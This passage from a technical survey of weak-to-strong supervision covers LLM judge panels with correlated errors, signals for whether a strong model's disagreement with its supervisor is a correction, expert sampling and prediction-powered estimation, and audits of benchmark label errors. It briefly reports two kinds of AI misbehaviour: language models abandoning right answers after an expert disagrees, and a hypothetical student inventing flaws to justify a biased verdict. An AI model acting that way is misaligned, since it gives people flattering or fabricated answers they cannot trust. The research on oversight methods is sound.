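For k = 9 judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 of 1,000 examples, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. People often disagree about these examples, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings. But differences in difficulty, which Kohli measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

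### Choosing more varied judges

Combining stronger and weaker models may make their errors more independent than combining models from different companies. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of a frontier model and a smaller open-weight model had an average correlation of only 0.07 on RewardBench. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own. Adding more independent votes doesn't guarantee a better verdict if the added judges are much less accurate.

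Two levels of ability also can't provide the three independent judges that the formula requires, because two of the three must come from the same level. Suppose the developer compares a frontier model that is 92% accurate with two open-weight models that are each 66% accurate. With the average correlations from RewardBench, the formula estimates the frontier model's accuracy at only about 79%. The open-weight models share many mistakes, and their agreement on those mistakes lowers the estimate for the model that differs from them. Shared mistakes can make a student look better or worse than it is, depending on which judges share them.

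Another option is to give the judges different information, as in the census experiment. One model could see only the code, another only the results of automated tests, and a third only a description of how the patch behaves. Their mistakes would probably be less alike, but each would be less accurate than a model that saw everything. All three could still miss a flaw that no single kind of evidence reveals. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that training three judges with independent errors may be impossible for some tasks.

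The judges should also reach their verdicts separately. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve language models proposed answers from outside sources in more than ten million trials. A model accepted a wrong answer more readily when it was already inclined to make that mistake. Such errors also reduced accuracy more than random errors at the same rate. If the student and an outside model discussed a patch before voting, they could reinforce a mistake both were already inclined to make, and their agreement would provide little new evidence.

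### Modeling the shared mistakes

A developer can try to estimate how judges' errors depend on one another instead of looking for independent judges. *CARE* (2026) combines scores from 11 to 20 language models and accounts for hidden factors that influence several of them at once. Some of these factors correspond to a text's length, style or readability. In its tests, the combined scores were more accurate than those from averaging, majority voting and similar methods.

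Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from physics in which each judge's vote can pull the others toward or away from it. They prove that the pattern of agreement can help classify patches even when individual verdicts don't. Suppose every judge calls half of the flawed patches and half of the safe ones flawed, so a single verdict gives no information about a patch. If the judges vote almost unanimously on flawed patches, whether for "flawed" or "safe", and split evenly on safe ones, a method based on how lopsided the vote is can classify almost every patch correctly, given enough judges. A method that assumes independence does no better than always guessing whichever type of patch is more common. With six language models as judges, their approach also beat standard methods on three real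 tasks: judging relevance, toxicity and summaries.

Better modeling can only use information that the votes contain. Kohli tried two methods, weighting judges by accuracy and the Dawid-Skene method. Even with the true answers available to set the weights, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Both methods treat the judges' errors as independent, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains from methods that model the dependence.

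A more basic difficulty is that the method needs information beyond the verdicts to identify which hidden factor is the truth. If several students have learned the programmer's distrust of long patches, their verdicts may reflect both whether a patch is flawed and how long it is. A statistical model might separate these two factors without showing which is which. The developer could recognize length as a bias because she can measure it, but she might miss a habit unrelated to anything she thought to measure.

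The average correlation can mislead her too. Hossain and colleagues found that when a small group of judges fails together, the average correlation across the panel can fall even as majority verdicts become less reliable. Discounting correlated votes worked better when most judges shared the same mistakes, while counting support from outside the group worked better when the mistakes were concentrated in one group. They therefore recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose the method. On eight further datasets, this procedure chose a plain majority vote every time.

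### Checking for contradictions

Some mistakes can be detected without a second judge because a model's answers contradict one another. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), a later paper in the line of work by Platanios and colleagues, adds logical rules about which answers can be true together. If a model reports that a patch leaks passwords and also calls it safe, at least one of those answers is wrong, no matter how many other models agree with both. In the paper's experiments, this method outperformed earlier ways of estimating accuracy without labels.

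Contradictory answers prove that an error exists, but consistent answers can also be wrong. For example, a student that has learned to call every long patch flawed can invent a matching flaw each time it is asked for one, and its answers would all be consistent with one another.

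## Flagging which individual disagreements are corrections

Some mistakes can be found because the model or its supervisor contradicts itself, but in most disagreements neither does. If the model calls a patch flawed and the supervising programmer calls it safe, the developer needs other evidence about the patch to decide which is right.

When a task has only two possible answers, exactly one side of a disagreement is right. The probability that a disagreement is a correction is therefore the probability that the supervisor is wrong, given that the model disagrees. Evidence that the supervisor is wrong is as useful as evidence that the model is right. With three or more possible answers, both can be wrong, so evidence against the supervisor's answer doesn't establish that the model's is right.

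### Scores that work on all inputs but not on disagreements

Researchers usually report how well a score detects wrong answers as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Only the order of the scores matters, so a high AUROC doesn't mean a score is calibrated.

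Most published figures cover all inputs, and they can be much higher than the figure for disagreements alone. Suppose the programmer is right on 7,000 of 10,000 patches. The model disagrees with her on 2,000, of which 1,600 are corrections and 400 are new errors. The developer tries to detect the programmer's mistakes with a score that is 1 if the model disagrees and 0 if it agrees. The score is 1 for 53.3% of her wrong verdicts (1,600 of 3,000) and 5.7% of her right ones (400 of 7,000). For a yes-or-no score,

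**AUROC = 1/2 + (share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged) / 2**

which gives 0.74. But among the 2,000 disagreements the score is always 1, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

A score that measures only how hard a patch is can have the same weakness. The programmer makes more mistakes on hard patches, so the score predicts her mistakes across all patches. But if the model also makes more mistakes on hard patches, a disagreement on a hard patch may be no more likely to be a correction than one on an easy patch.

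### The student's own confidence

The simplest score is the probability that the student gives to its own answer. If the student is calibrated on disagreements, nine out of ten disagreements at 90% confidence are corrections. But a student that learned from the programmer's verdicts may be calibrated to those verdicts instead of to the truth. In that case, she disagrees with the student on 100 of every 1,000 patches that it classifies with 90% confidence, and the 90% doesn't show how many of those disagreements are corrections. Most will be if she was tired and careless, but few will be if she noticed something that the student missed.

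Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, tested confidence on real disagreements between language models and human labels. The task was to decide whether one text was factually consistent with another. They averaged the probabilities from four language models, each with four prompts. Where the combined answer contradicted the dataset's label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either answer. The correction shares in the last column follow from their published percentages, which are based on 160 examples per dataset.

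| Dataset | Disagreements | Corrections, as a share of all examples | Correction share q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| Fact verification (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

On three of the four datasets, the models made more new errors than corrections, so accepting all their answers would have made the labels less accurate. Confidence helped identify the corrections. When the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the labels they contradicted were wrong.

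Nahum and colleagues also applied this to training data, either deleting or flipping the labels that the models contradicted with high confidence. With a high enough confidence cutoff, both changes improved a classifier trained on the data, and flipping worked better than deleting. Making the same changes to random examples gave no such improvement.

The researchers had not trained these language models to imitate the labels they were checking, whereas a weak-to-strong student has learned from its supervisor. Liu and colleagues retrained students on the examples the students were most confident about, and found that confidence can still be useful after such training. But that result concerns average accuracy and doesn't show how many of a student's confident disagreements with its supervisor are corrections.

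### Predicting whether the student knows the answer

A model can also learn to predict whether it will answer a question correctly. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer. They use it to decide when to replace a weak label:

1. Ask the strong model questions from a dataset with true answers and record which ones it gets right.
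2. Use these records to train the model to predict P(IK).
3. On questions with weak labels, replace the label with the strong model's own answer wherever P(IK) is above 0.8.
4. Keep the other weak labels, but adjust them slightly toward the labels of similar questions.
5. Train the student on the resulting mixture.

The model learns to predict P(IK) and to do the task in the same training run. Step 3 affects only the cases where the strong model and the supervisor disagree, and it treats a disagreement as a correction if P(IK) is high.

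The researchers used GPT-2 as the supervisor and a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters as the student. They trained P(IK) on ARC, a set of school science questions, and tested the students on three other datasets, converted to two-answer tasks.

| Task | Plain training | Confidence loss | Labels chosen with P(IK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% |
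| Commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% |

With a stronger supervisor, leaving out P(IK) lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on SciQ, 1.1 on BoolQ and 2.5 on CosmosQA. These drops were larger than those from leaving out the adjustment in step 4.

The prediction was less reliable on tasks unlike the one it was trained on. The table shows its AUROC for telling the strong model's right answers from its wrong ones.

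| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CosmosQA | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

A developer who trained P(IK) on science questions and then used it to decide which labels to replace in mathematics would be choosing almost at random, and without true answers in mathematics she wouldn't know it. Even the high scores are for all questions, including the many on which the strong model and the supervisor agree, so they don't measure how well P(IK) works on disagreements alone.

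### A second model's surprise

A model's own confidence can't expose a mistake that it makes confidently, but another model may give that answer a low probability. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use this as a warning. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the first model's answer. It doesn't write an answer itself, but it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in the one it reads. Cross-model perplexity, or CMP, measures how improbable the whole answer is:

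**CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | question and earlier tokens))**

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p is the verifier's probability. For an answer of one token, CMP is simply 1/p. If the verifier gives the answer "flawed" a probability of 80%, CMP is 1.25, and if it gives 20%, CMP is 5.

The researchers compared CMP with the first model's own entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting the first model's mistakes across 14 or 15 pairs of models.

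| Test | Model's own entropy | CMP |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions), with a text to consult | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| TriviaQA, without a text | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On MMLU, CMP was better for 12 of the 15 pairs, and the verifier didn't have to be larger. OLMo-7B's own entropy detected its mistakes no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), but CMP from Qwen-7B, a model of the same size, scored 0.90.

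CMP can fail when the two models are almost equally accurate. On TriviaQA with a text provided, Mistral-7B answered 64% of questions correctly and Qwen-7B answered 65%. With Qwen as the verifier, CMP scored 0.42, slightly worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85.

Gorbett and Jana did not test a verifier that was less accurate than the model it checked, as is the case when a weak supervisor checks a strong student. CMP may work poorly there, because a confidently wrong supervisor gives the right answer a low probability. The resulting high CMP would mark the student's correction as a likely mistake.

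The developer could instead use the student to verify the supervisor's answers. On a two-answer task with one-token answers, however, ranking disagreements by CMP gives the same order as ranking them by the student's confidence. If the student assigns 90% probability to its own answer, it assigns 10% to the supervisor's, and CMP is 10. At 80%, CMP is 5. New evidence would have to come from a third model, preferably one that doesn't share the student's mistakes.

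It is also unclear how well CMP distinguishes one disagreement from another. Gorbett and Jana compared it with a flag that records only whether the verifier's answer differs from the first model's. For the 13 MMLU pairs where the verifier was more than five points more accurate, the flag had an average AUROC of 0.756 and CMP had 0.749. On GSM8K, the flag scored 0.898 and CMP scored 0.623. The flag has the same value for every disagreement, so it can't rank them. CMP can rank them, but much of its overall score may come from separating disagreements from agreements.

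One result suggests that CMP does more than this. When Llama-3-8B verified OLMo-7B's answers to MMLU questions, average CMP when only OLMo was wrong was nine times the average for the other three cases (both models right, both wrong, and only Llama wrong). If OLMo were the supervisor and Llama the student, "only OLMo wrong" would be a correction and "only Llama wrong" a new error. But a few extreme values can produce a high average, so this doesn't show how often CMP would rank a correction above a new error.

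### Comparing answers from several models

The second model has to be different enough from the first for their disagreement to be informative. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), for example, compares a small model with a near-identical copy that stores its weights less precisely. The best score based on the copy's probability for the original answer was about as good at detecting mistakes as the original model's entropy. A yes-or-no flag for whether the copy's answer changed was less informative. Presenting the answer options to the same model in a different order helped more than using the less precise copy.

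Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, used five models of similar size from different companies. They sampled several answers from each and measured how similar the answers were in meaning:

**cross-model gap = average similarity among the model's own answers − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers**

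A model that keeps repeating one wrong answer appears certain if the developer looks only at its own answers. If other models answer differently, the gap between its answers and theirs is large. Hamidieh and colleagues looked at the 5% of cases where a model's own answers varied least, and found that this gap was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The difference between wrong and right answers shrank as the model's own answers varied more. Comparing models is therefore most useful for detecting confident mistakes, but it can't detect a mistake that all the models make.

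### Reading the supervisor's internal state

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, try to detect the supervisor's mistakes from its internal activations. Their trust function is a small neural network that takes the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token of its answer and predicts whether the answer is right. They train it on a source dataset with true labels, use it to score weak labels on other data, and train the student only on the highest-scoring labels.

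The average AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.92 across general knowledge, mathematics and chess. For general knowledge, the researchers trained the function on MMLU and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. With the smallest Qwen3 model as supervisor, the AUROC was almost perfect on three of those datasets, 0.85 on science questions, and 0.76 on questions about social situations.

Students trained on the selected labels were often about as accurate as those trained on the same number of true labels. The table gives examples.

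| Task and student | Weak labels without trust scores | Weak labels with the highest trust scores | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

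For general knowledge, the researchers used true labels on the new data to decide how many weak labels to keep, but not which ones. They also describe setting the cutoff with a small labeled sample. When they aimed for at most 10% wrong labels, this method kept 16% of the weak labels and met the target.

These results show that the function can find good training examples, but not that the student is right wherever the function gives a low score. In chess, the function tended to give easier puzzles higher scores, so a low score may mean that a puzzle is hard, and the student could be wrong about it too. The AUROC figures cover all the supervisor's answers, not just those the student contradicts.

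The function also depends on the format of the task. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, its AUROC fell to 0.56. A modest number of labeled examples is enough to train a usable function, though more improve it. In one chess test, the AUROC was 0.76 with 100 examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

The method can't be used on the programmer, because a developer has no access to her internal activations. The developer could train a model to predict her mistakes from the patches, but that would require true labels for many of her past verdicts. These results also wouldn't show how well that approach works, because it is a different method.

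### Calibrating confidence without labels

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* calibrates a model's confidence in a single answer by comparing pairs of its answers:

1. Choose a confidence score, such as the average probability of the answer's tokens, or train a small model to predict from internal activations whether a repeated answer will match.
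2. On a separate set of unlabeled questions, generate two answers to each.
3. Record the score of the first answer and whether the second matches it.
4. Fit a curve that gives the share of matching answers at each score and never falls as the score rises.
5. For a new question, generate one answer and read its confidence from the curve.

If the second answer matches on 80 of 100 questions with an original score of about 95%, the method lowers the confidence to 80%. A single match or mismatch reveals little about one question, but the match rate over many questions measures how consistent the model is at that score.

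The researchers tested 36 combinations of models and datasets. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, calibrated by agreement | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Learned score, two answers per training question | 0.083 | 0.685 |
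| Learned score, five answers per training question | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Learned score, trained and calibrated with true labels | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Comparing each answer with 100 others | 0.090 | 0.836 |

Calibrating the token probabilities removed about two-thirds of the calibration error but left the AUROC almost unchanged. Calibration therefore gives a better estimate of the model's overall accuracy but doesn't make it easier to tell which answers are wrong.

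The method's formal guarantee concerns how often answers match, not how often they are right. For all answers with the same reported confidence,

**|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |match rate − confidence| + |accuracy − match rate|**

The guarantee applies only to the first term on the right, which shrinks as the number of unlabeled questions grows. Measuring the second term requires true answers. If a student wrongly calls a patch flawed in 95% of its attempts, an accurate prediction of the match rate would give that new error a confidence of about 95%.

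### Why a good flag can lower accuracy

Suppose the developer has a flag that accepts 80% of corrections and 30% of new errors, with an AUROC of 0.75 on disagreements alone. The developer uses the model's verdict on disagreements that the flag accepts and the programmer's verdict on all other patches. As before, the programmer is right on 7,000 of 10,000 patches, and the model disagrees with the programmer on 2,000.

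If 1,600 of the disagreements are corrections, accepting all of them gives 7,000 + 1,600 − 400 = 8,200 right verdicts, or 82.0%. Accepting only the flagged ones adds 1,280 corrections and 120 new errors, which gives 8,160 right verdicts, or 81.6%. This is worse because it loses 320 corrections and avoids only 280 new errors.

If only 800 of the disagreements are corrections and 1,200 are new errors, accepting every disagreement gives 7,000 + 800 − 1,200 = 6,600 right verdicts, or 66.0%. Accepting only the flagged disagreements lets in 640 corrections and 360 new errors, which raises accuracy to 72.8%.

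Let t be the share of corrections that the flag accepts, f the share of new errors that it accepts, and q the correction share. Using the flag is better than keeping all the programmer's verdicts if it accepts more corrections than new errors:

**q > f / (t + f)**

It is better than accepting every disagreement if it rejects more new errors than corrections:

**q < (1 − f) / (2 − t − f)**

With t = 80% and f = 30%, the flag is the best of the three choices when q is between 27% and 78%.

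| Correction share q | Keep the programmer's verdicts | Accept every disagreement | Use the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70.0% | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| 40% | 70.0% | 66.0% | 72.8% |
| 60% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| 80% | 70.0% | 82.0% | 81.6% |

The flag is equally good at telling corrections from new errors in every row. The developer needs at least a rough estimate of q to decide whether to use it. The estimate of about 65% from Goel and colleagues' experiments falls within the useful range, but q could be quite different for her patches. If she has a graded score instead of a fixed flag, she can accept more disagreements when q is high and fewer when it is low.

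*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) reports a similar problem in language models that could revise their answers after an expert disagreed. A model that is right on 85% of two-answer questions has 85 right answers to lose for every 15 wrong ones it could fix, so it gains accuracy only if it revises wrong answers at more than 85/15, or 5.7, times the rate at which it revises right ones. In the study, this break-even ratio ranged from roughly 5 to 9. Two open-weight models revised wrong answers at four to six times the rate of right ones, and three proprietary models at only 1.1 to 2.9 times. All five lost accuracy, by 1.9 to 16.1 points, and 70% of their revisions replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Of the models tested, only Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded its break-even ratio, and its accuracy did not fall.

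### Labels and tests for each signal

The signals differ in whether they need true labels and in how closely their tests resemble a weak-to-strong disagreement.

| Signal | True labels needed to build it | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of several language models | None | Disagreements with human labels that the researchers had not trained the models on |
| P(IK) | A labeled dataset, which can cover another task | All of a strong model's answers, and the accuracy of students trained with it |
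| Cross-model perplexity | None | All of a model's answers, with a verifier at least as accurate |
| Cross-model gap | None | All of a model's answers, with other models of similar size |
| Trust function | A labeled dataset with the same task format | All of a weak supervisor's answers, and the accuracy of students trained with it |
| Agreement-based calibration | None | All of a model's answers |

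None of these tests measures how well a signal separates corrections from new errors when a strong student disagrees with the weak supervisor that trained it. The test by Nahum and colleagues comes closest, because it examines disagreements directly. P(IK) and trust functions have improved weak-to-strong students, but a student can improve even if the signal poorly classifies the student's remaining disagreements.

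Researchers could fill this gap with existing weak-to-strong benchmarks, because they have true labels. They would train the student, keep only the test inputs where it disagrees with its supervisor, and calculate each signal's AUROC on those inputs. A developer without true labels can use four of the six signals, but she can't work out t, f or q for her own patches unless someone checks some of the disagreements.

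## Checking a sample of disagreements by hand

A developer can measure the correction share q directly if trusted experts can judge some of the patches. She draws a random sample of the disagreements, asks the experts to decide each one, and counts the corrections. She needs true labels only for the sampled disagreements.

### The gain from 100 verdicts

On a two-answer task, the student's gain over its supervisor is D(2q − 1). If the experts judge n disagreements, the standard error of the gain, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is

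**standard error = 2D × √(q(1 − q)/n)**

Suppose the model disagrees with the programmer on 20% of patches, and the experts side with the model on 80 of 100 sampled disagreements. The estimated gain is 0.20 × 0.60 = 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 × 0.20 × √(0.16/100) = 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors on either side, is roughly 9 to 15 points.

If she spread the same 100 labels over all patches, her estimate of the gain would be much less precise. About 80 of them would go to agreements, which contribute nothing to the gain. If each correction scores +1 (16% of patches), each new error −1 (4%) and each agreement 0, the variance of the scores is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186, so the standard error is √(0.186/100) = 4.3 points. She would need about 725 labels spread this way to match the precision of 100 labeled disagreements.

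If she only wants to know whether the model is better than the programmer, D doesn't affect how many verdicts she needs, because it multiplies the gain and its standard error equally. The gain is two standard errors above zero after about 100 verdicts if q = 60%, and after about 400 if q = 55%. With three or more possible answers, the experts can also find that both sides are wrong, which scores 0. The gain is D times the average score.

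The sample must be random. Suppose q is 95% among the quarter of disagreements on which the model is most confident and 75% among the rest, which makes it 80% overall. If the experts check only the confident quarter, perhaps because an automatic score ranked those cases first, the estimated gain is 18 points instead of 12. The developer can still use the score to divide the disagreements into groups, then sample randomly within each group and weight the results by group size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses a model's stated confidence in this way. The estimate is valid even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence only determines the groups.

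Labels on disagreements are enough to compare two models' accuracy, but not their F1 scores. The F1 score, which developers often prefer when flaws are rare, combines the share of real flaws that a model finds with the share of its warnings that are right. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, restated here with ten patches, four of them flawed. Model A calls three patches flawed that model B calls safe, and only one of those is flawed. Both models call another three flawed and the last four safe. If the other three flaws are in patches that both called safe, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0. If they are in the patches that both called flawed, A scores 0.80 and B scores higher, at 0.86.

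Fernández-Barrios and colleagues compared 3,200 pairs of classifiers, using 500 inputs per pair. In about 79% of comparisons, labeling only the disagreements was enough to guarantee choosing a classifier whose F1 score was within 0.01 of the better one's. Extending that guarantee to every comparison required labeling some agreements too, which brought the average total to about 75 labels per pair.

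### Why accuracy also requires a sample of agreements

The 12-point gain shows that the model is more accurate than the programmer, but not how accurate it is. If the developer knows that the programmer is right on 70% of patches, she can add the gain and conclude that the model is right on 82%. If she doesn't know the programmer's accuracy, the sample shows only that corrections make up 16% of all patches. The model could be right on all of the patches where it agrees with the programmer, or on none of them, so its accuracy could be anything from 16% to 96%.

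Counting every agreement as correct, which would give 96% in this example, can bias the estimate. Medical researchers sometimes did something similar when they compared a new test with an imperfect older one and used a third test only where the two disagreed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods, reports that experts typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates.

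*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 examples on which GPT-4o or o3-mini contradicted the human labels, and found that many of the labels were wrong. Counting those cases in the models' favor would raise GPT-4o's accuracy to 91%. The paper calls this conclusion premature, because the annotators may also have made mistakes on examples where the models agreed with them.

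A second random sample, drawn from the agreements, fills the gap. If r is the share of agreements that are right, then

**student accuracy = Dq + (1 − D)r**

In the example, r is 82.5%, so the model's accuracy is 0.16 + 0.80 × 0.825 = 82%. The same two samples give the programmer's accuracy, D(1 − q) + (1 − D)r = 70%.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), checking the second sample, drawn from uncontested labels, lowered the estimate of a language model's accuracy. The model labeled online shopping data, and a panel of other models contested 11.1% of its labels. About two-thirds of the contested labels were wrong, so the model's accuracy would be 92.6% if all the uncontested labels were right. Experts then checked 400 uncontested labels. They found no mistakes in the 100 on which the panel was unanimous and 12 in the 300 on which it was divided. After weighting these results by the size of each group, the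 researchers lowered the estimate to 90.5%.

The best way to divide the labels between disagreements and agreements depends on what the developer wants to know. Labels on disagreements are most useful for deciding whether the model should replace the programmer. Labels on agreements are most useful for deciding whether the model is accurate enough to use, because agreements make up most of the patches and so contribute most of the uncertainty about its accuracy. With 100 disagreements and 100 agreements, the standard error of the model's accuracy is 3.1 points, and with 40 disagreements and 160 agreements it falls to 2.7 points.

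### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can make a small sample more informative by combining it with predictions for the patches that nobody checked. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for this. To estimate an average, it uses

**estimate = average prediction over all unlabeled inputs − average of (prediction − truth) over the labeled inputs**

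The second term measures the predictions' average error, and subtracting it removes their bias. Survey statisticians already knew this formula as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

Suppose another language model judges the student's verdict on every patch and marks 85% of them correct. Experts check 100 random patches and find that the judge marked four wrong verdicts correct and one correct verdict wrong. The judge therefore overestimates the student's accuracy by 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 82%. If there are many unlabeled patches, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.2 points, compared with 3.8 points using the experts' labels alone.

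The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but its basic form requires that the labeled and unlabeled patches come from the same source and that the judge was not trained on the labels used to correct it.

A bad judge can make the estimate less precise. If the developer treats the programmer's agreement as a prediction that the model is right, this prediction is wrong on 30% of patches: the 16% that are corrections and the 14% that are shared errors. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is 5.5 points, which is worse than ignoring the programmer. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by adjusting the method to the quality of the predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the adjusted estimate in a form equivalent to

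**estimate = λ × (average prediction over the unlabeled inputs) + average of (truth − λ × prediction) over the labeled inputs**

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a well-chosen λ it is at least as precise as an estimate from the labels alone. For the programmer, the best λ is about 0.03, because her agreement barely helps predict whether the model is right. The model is right on 82.5% of the patches where she agrees and 80% of those where she disagrees.

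*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) divides the inputs into groups and chooses a separate λ for each, which helps when the judge is more reliable on some groups than others. Agreements and disagreements are natural groups here. To estimate the gain, the developer needs predictions only for the disagreements. If a language model decides 90% of them correctly, with its mistakes split evenly between the two sides, 100 expert verdicts give a standard error of about 1.3 points instead of 1.6.

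### What audits of disputed labels found

Researchers have checked many cases in which a model contradicted a benchmark's answer key. The key has the same role as the programmer's verdicts, and the share of cases in which the researchers judged the model right corresponds to q.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten datasets of images, text and audio in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. For each dataset, they used a trained model's probabilities to flag the labels most likely to be wrong. For each flagged example that was checked, five crowd workers chose the original label, the model's label, both or neither. On average, 51% of the flagged labels had the support of fewer than three workers.

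The model was right much less often than that. On ImageNet, the workers' decisions on 5,440 flagged photographs were:

| Workers' decision | Share of flagged photographs |
|---|---|
| Original label | 46% |
| Model's label | 26% |
| Both labels | 11% |
| Neither label | 5% |
| No majority | 11% |

On CIFAR-10, a majority of reviewers chose the model's label for only 18 of 275 flagged pictures. The models had learned from labels of the same kind, so they are closer than most language models to a student checking its own supervisor. Northcutt and colleagues also found that larger networks reproduced more of the systematic label errors, the opposite of what Burns and colleagues saw in larger students.

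Later audits used language models. *DeepFact* (2026) compared an AI fact-checking agent's verdicts with the labels on collections of factual claims. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined a set of programming problems in which automatic tests decide whether a solution is correct. A follow-up, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checked answers from GPT-5.6-Sol that graders had rejected on four physics benchmarks.

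| Audit | Cases checked | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | All disagreements among 640 examples | Two of the researchers, who saw neither answer | 28% to 62% for the models, depending on the dataset |
| *DeepFact*, scientific claims | 10 disagreements that the judges could resolve | Experts who didn't know which answer was whose | 4 of 10 for the model |
| *DeepFact*, another collection | 30 sampled disagreements | Experts working blind, with search engines and language models | 28 of 30 for the model |
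| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts | At least six software engineers per problem | 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks that an automatic filter flagged | Five software engineers per task | 249 tasks broken |
| Ansari and colleagues | 250 questions with rejected answers | Physics PhD students | 57% flawed questions or keys, 38% grading mistakes, 5% model errors |

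The two results from *DeepFact* show how much q can vary for one model. Many disagreements may also have no clear winner. Of 29 disagreements about scientific claims, 12 involved a label that the supplied evidence didn't support, and the experts weren't confident enough to decide another 7.

The coding figures are not estimates of q, because the model may have answered a flawed question incorrectly. In 35.5% of the problems that OpenAI audited in SWE-bench Verified, the tests were so strict that they rejected many correct solutions. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. A correct solution with a different function name would fail, but o3's solution could still have been wrong for another reason. Many flaws remained even though three engineers had screened each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

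In physics, the 38% are clear corrections. One grader, for example, rejected P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Some of the flawed questions have wrong keys, so the model may have been right, and others are too ambiguous to have a single answer. Between 38% and 95% of the disagreements should therefore be decided in the model's favor.

Most of these audits also left the agreements unchecked. Ansari and colleagues did not review the 252 answers that the graders had accepted in the same runs. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever their combined models agreed with it. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% after their corrections, but the new figure still counts answers as correct where the models and the labels share a mistake.

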